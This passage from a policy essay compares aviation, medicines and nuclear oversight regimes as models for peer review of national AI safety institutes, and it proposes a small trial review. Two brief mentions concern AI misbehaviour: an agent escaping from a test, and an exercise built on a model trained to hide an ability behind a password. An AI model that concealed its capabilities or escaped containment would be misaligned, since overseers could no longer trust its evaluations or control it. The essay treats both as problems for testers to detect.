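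ICAO also sees a positive effect in states' results over repeated audits, but the evidence is mixed. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. If audits reliably improved oversight, fewer scores would probably have fallen, although stricter questions or a growing airline industry could explain some of the declines.

The scheme is hard to keep up to date. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audits and other activities in 2025 and seven postponements. At that rate, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach all 193 members once. Its new head of monitoring, Serkan Simitcioglu, sees a clear need to explore time limits on old audit results, but ICAO has not made a decision.

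Scoring AI institutes would be premature. Because there are so few institutes and no agreed questions, a difference between 62% and 71% would mean very little. The yes-or-no format could still be useful for a few basic points, such as whether someone can stop a dangerous test at any hour.

### Maturity levels for medicines regulators

WHO began assessing vaccine regulators in 1997, according to PAHO's *The WHO global benchmarking tool (GBT)*. WHO's current tool covers a wider range of medical products. It examines the national regulatory system as a whole, as well as functions such as inspection, laboratory testing and clinical trial oversight. The tool has about 300 indicators and four maturity levels, according to the Gates Foundation, which funded its development. Level 3 is the minimum for effective local oversight, and WHO assigns levels separately for medicines and vaccine production.

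The indicators cover staffing, including whether a regulator has assigned enough competent people to a function and whether it has a training plan. The result counts toward the maturity level, so there is no separate public figure for staffing like ICAO's. WHO's *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs)* (2026), updated in August, names only regulators at levels 3 and 4. Most of the world's regulators have not reached level 3. A reader of the list can't tell whether a missing country has too few inspectors, has poor laws, or has never been assessed.

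To become a WHO Listed Authority, a regulator has to pass a performance evaluation as well as the benchmarking (WHO, 2025). Regulators in other countries can then use its decisions instead of repeating the work, which gives regulators a practical reason to apply. In July 2026 WHO published a first interim list of 12 medical device regulators eligible for a transitional version of this status (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*). RAPS's *WHO drafts policy on designating regulators* describes a draft policy under which a listing would normally last at least five years, unless something changed that could harm the regulator's performance.

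Five years is too long for an AI institute, but the reward could work well. Few countries can afford to test every frontier model themselves. If a government knew that reviewers had examined Japan's or Britain's testers, it would have more reason to rely on their results. An institute could then argue to its own government that it needed the staff to keep its status.

### An IAEA for AI, or certificates for countries

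Proposals for international oversight of AI usually go much further than peer review. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have both proposed an agency like the IAEA. According to CIRSD, a think tank, the AI experts Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus have argued for something similar. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, September 2026), by a former president of Ireland and a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, argues more broadly that governments have managed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and now have to do the same for AI.

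"An IAEA for AI" can mean several things, because the IAEA both runs safeguards inspections and helps regulators improve. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes options that vary in how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on their own compliance. Bodies like ICAO go further and check whether states have adopted good rules, and sometimes whether they enforce them. In the most intrusive, inspectors might detect and visit large data centres, much as IAEA safeguards inspectors visit reactors. An IRRS-style review would be closer to ICAO's audits than to these inspections, but less intrusive than the audits because the host would have to invite it.

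*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes one of the most detailed designs. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt minimum standards into its law and show that it could enforce them reliably. Each country's regulator would oversee local companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to enter the leading laboratories. The organization could monitor companies directly for countries that lacked the staff and asked for help.

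Participating countries would enforce the certificates by refusing imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to export specialized chips to those countries. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade rules a condition of certification, so that members don't leave enforcement to others.

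The proposal would attach far greater consequences to staffing than an IRRS mission does. A government that could lose access to foreign markets because its regulator had too few engineers would quickly find the money to hire more. The regulator's managers would also have a strong reason to exaggerate what their staff could do, so the examiners would have to test competence themselves rather than rely on self-ratings.

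Trade restrictions work best when the target country has more to lose than the countries imposing them. Many countries depend on American AI models and seem very unlikely to refuse them because the US government had not applied for a certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left the agreement, others might follow, and they suggest that a small group of countries could start and add members later. Their plan also assumes that countries with advanced AI already have capable regulators, but most AI institutes are not capable regulators.

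### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Many specialists reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that the two are too different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives some reasons. Nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials found in few places, while people can copy technical knowledge about AI indefinitely. Trained models are software, and companies profit from spreading them widely. AI also has no obvious threshold like a first nuclear weapon, since its strategic value grows gradually.

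These are good arguments against an agency that tries to control who has AI by counting chips or models, as safeguards inspectors account for uranium. They are much weaker against peer review, because a reviewer can check whether an institute employs a competent biologist without counting anything that can be copied. Most of the debate has concerned weapons, which are a different precedent from the reviews of civil nuclear regulators. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) examines 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and describes the prominent analogy as one with nuclear weapons.

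Secrecy and rivalry are more serious objections to a review. Trager and colleagues warn that countries might use a monitoring body to learn about their rivals' technology, as some are believed to have done through the IAEA. The IAEA was easier to run because the major powers shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas their interests in AI diverge more. An AI institute's staff know the weaknesses of unreleased models and the methods that expose them, so a reviewer from a rival country could learn something valuable without entering a company's offices.

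The civil nuclear reviews show that rival countries can still cooperate in some areas. A former head of Britain's nuclear regulator led the 2025 mission to China, and the United States has hosted reviewers and sent them abroad. But those teams dealt with civil reactors and radiation sources, not weapons programmes. Civil and military uses are harder to separate in AI because the same model can be useful to a company, an army and a spy.

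Some critics doubt that even a trusted agency could influence a determined government. In *Lawfare*, Akash Wasil argues that proposals for an IAEA for AI must account for the trouble nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have had in Iran, Syria and Russia. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage supports the idea and says such an agency would need expertise, neutrality and a highly international staff. But he observes that the IAEA largely had these qualities, and countries still went to war over Iran in 2025. A peer review would have even less power over a government that refused to take part. It could help only institutes that wanted to improve or could gain from showing they were competent.

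### The diplomacy of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Days later the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 19 November Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the United States had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

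None of these announcements mentions the people who test AI systems, but the incident channel may create a need for them. If China reports that an agent has escaped from a test, someone in Washington has to know enough to tell whether the problem is serious, and Beijing needs the same expertise for American reports. As a first step, the two governments could exchange written descriptions of the competences they expect in the staff who handle such reports, which would reveal almost nothing about their models. They are unlikely to visit each other's testers while they are still arguing about chips.

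According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), world leaders at the UN called in September for coordination, stronger national capacity and slower development of AI. Aguirre, who heads a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, welcomed this but wanted practical solutions. Peer reviews could be one for countries with small institutes, whose staff would learn from visiting reviewers and from joining review teams abroad.

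### The smallest review that could be tried now

A first trial could involve one institute, one task and five reviewers. Britain's institute is the most plausible host, and the task could be testing a model before release. An official from another member of the network, such as Canada or Singapore, would run the review. Three reviewers could come from different AI institutes, and the other two might be a computer security specialist and a nuclear regulator who has served on IRRS missions. All five would declare any shares in AI companies and their recent employers.

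The participants would first agree on about ten short criteria. Most could come from the IAEA's rules on staffing plans, training, conflicts of interest and the use of outside experts. Two or three would have to be new, covering the containment of dangerous tests and the approval of new settings. A month before the visit, the host would send the reviewers a self-assessment and a competence map like the one above.

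The visit could last five working days, or 25 reviewer-days. That is about a tenth of the 260 reviewer-days of the 2010 mission to the United States, but the reviewers would examine one task instead of a whole national system. They would follow one finished test from the first plan to the final report and ask the staff why they trusted the result.

Reviewers could also watch the staff work on a problem with a known answer, which IRRS missions do not normally do. For example, researchers can train an open-weight model to hide an ability unless the user enters a password. The reviewers would know what the ability was, and the host's testers would have two days to find it. One exercise would be too small to grade the institute, and failure might only mean that the ability was very well hidden. But the reviewers could still learn from how the testers searched and how confident they were in their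 conclusion.

The trial would need either a developer's written permission to show reviewers the finished test, or a test of a model that is already public. It could be run without a treaty or a new agency. The host would have to set aside staff for the self-assessment, and the reviewers' employers would have to spare them for about two weeks, including preparation. The host should also agree in advance to publish the findings, with only dangerous details and trade secrets removed. For each finding, the reviewers should name whoever can act on it, including the ministry if the problem is money. Six months later, the reviewers could check progress by video and leave a finding open until the work was complete.

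They should also publish a separate list of the problems the host did not mention in its self-assessment. IRRS reviewers raised such problems in South Africa and Japan. If five visitors found no such problems at an AI institute, a good self-assessment might be enough, and it would cost much less.
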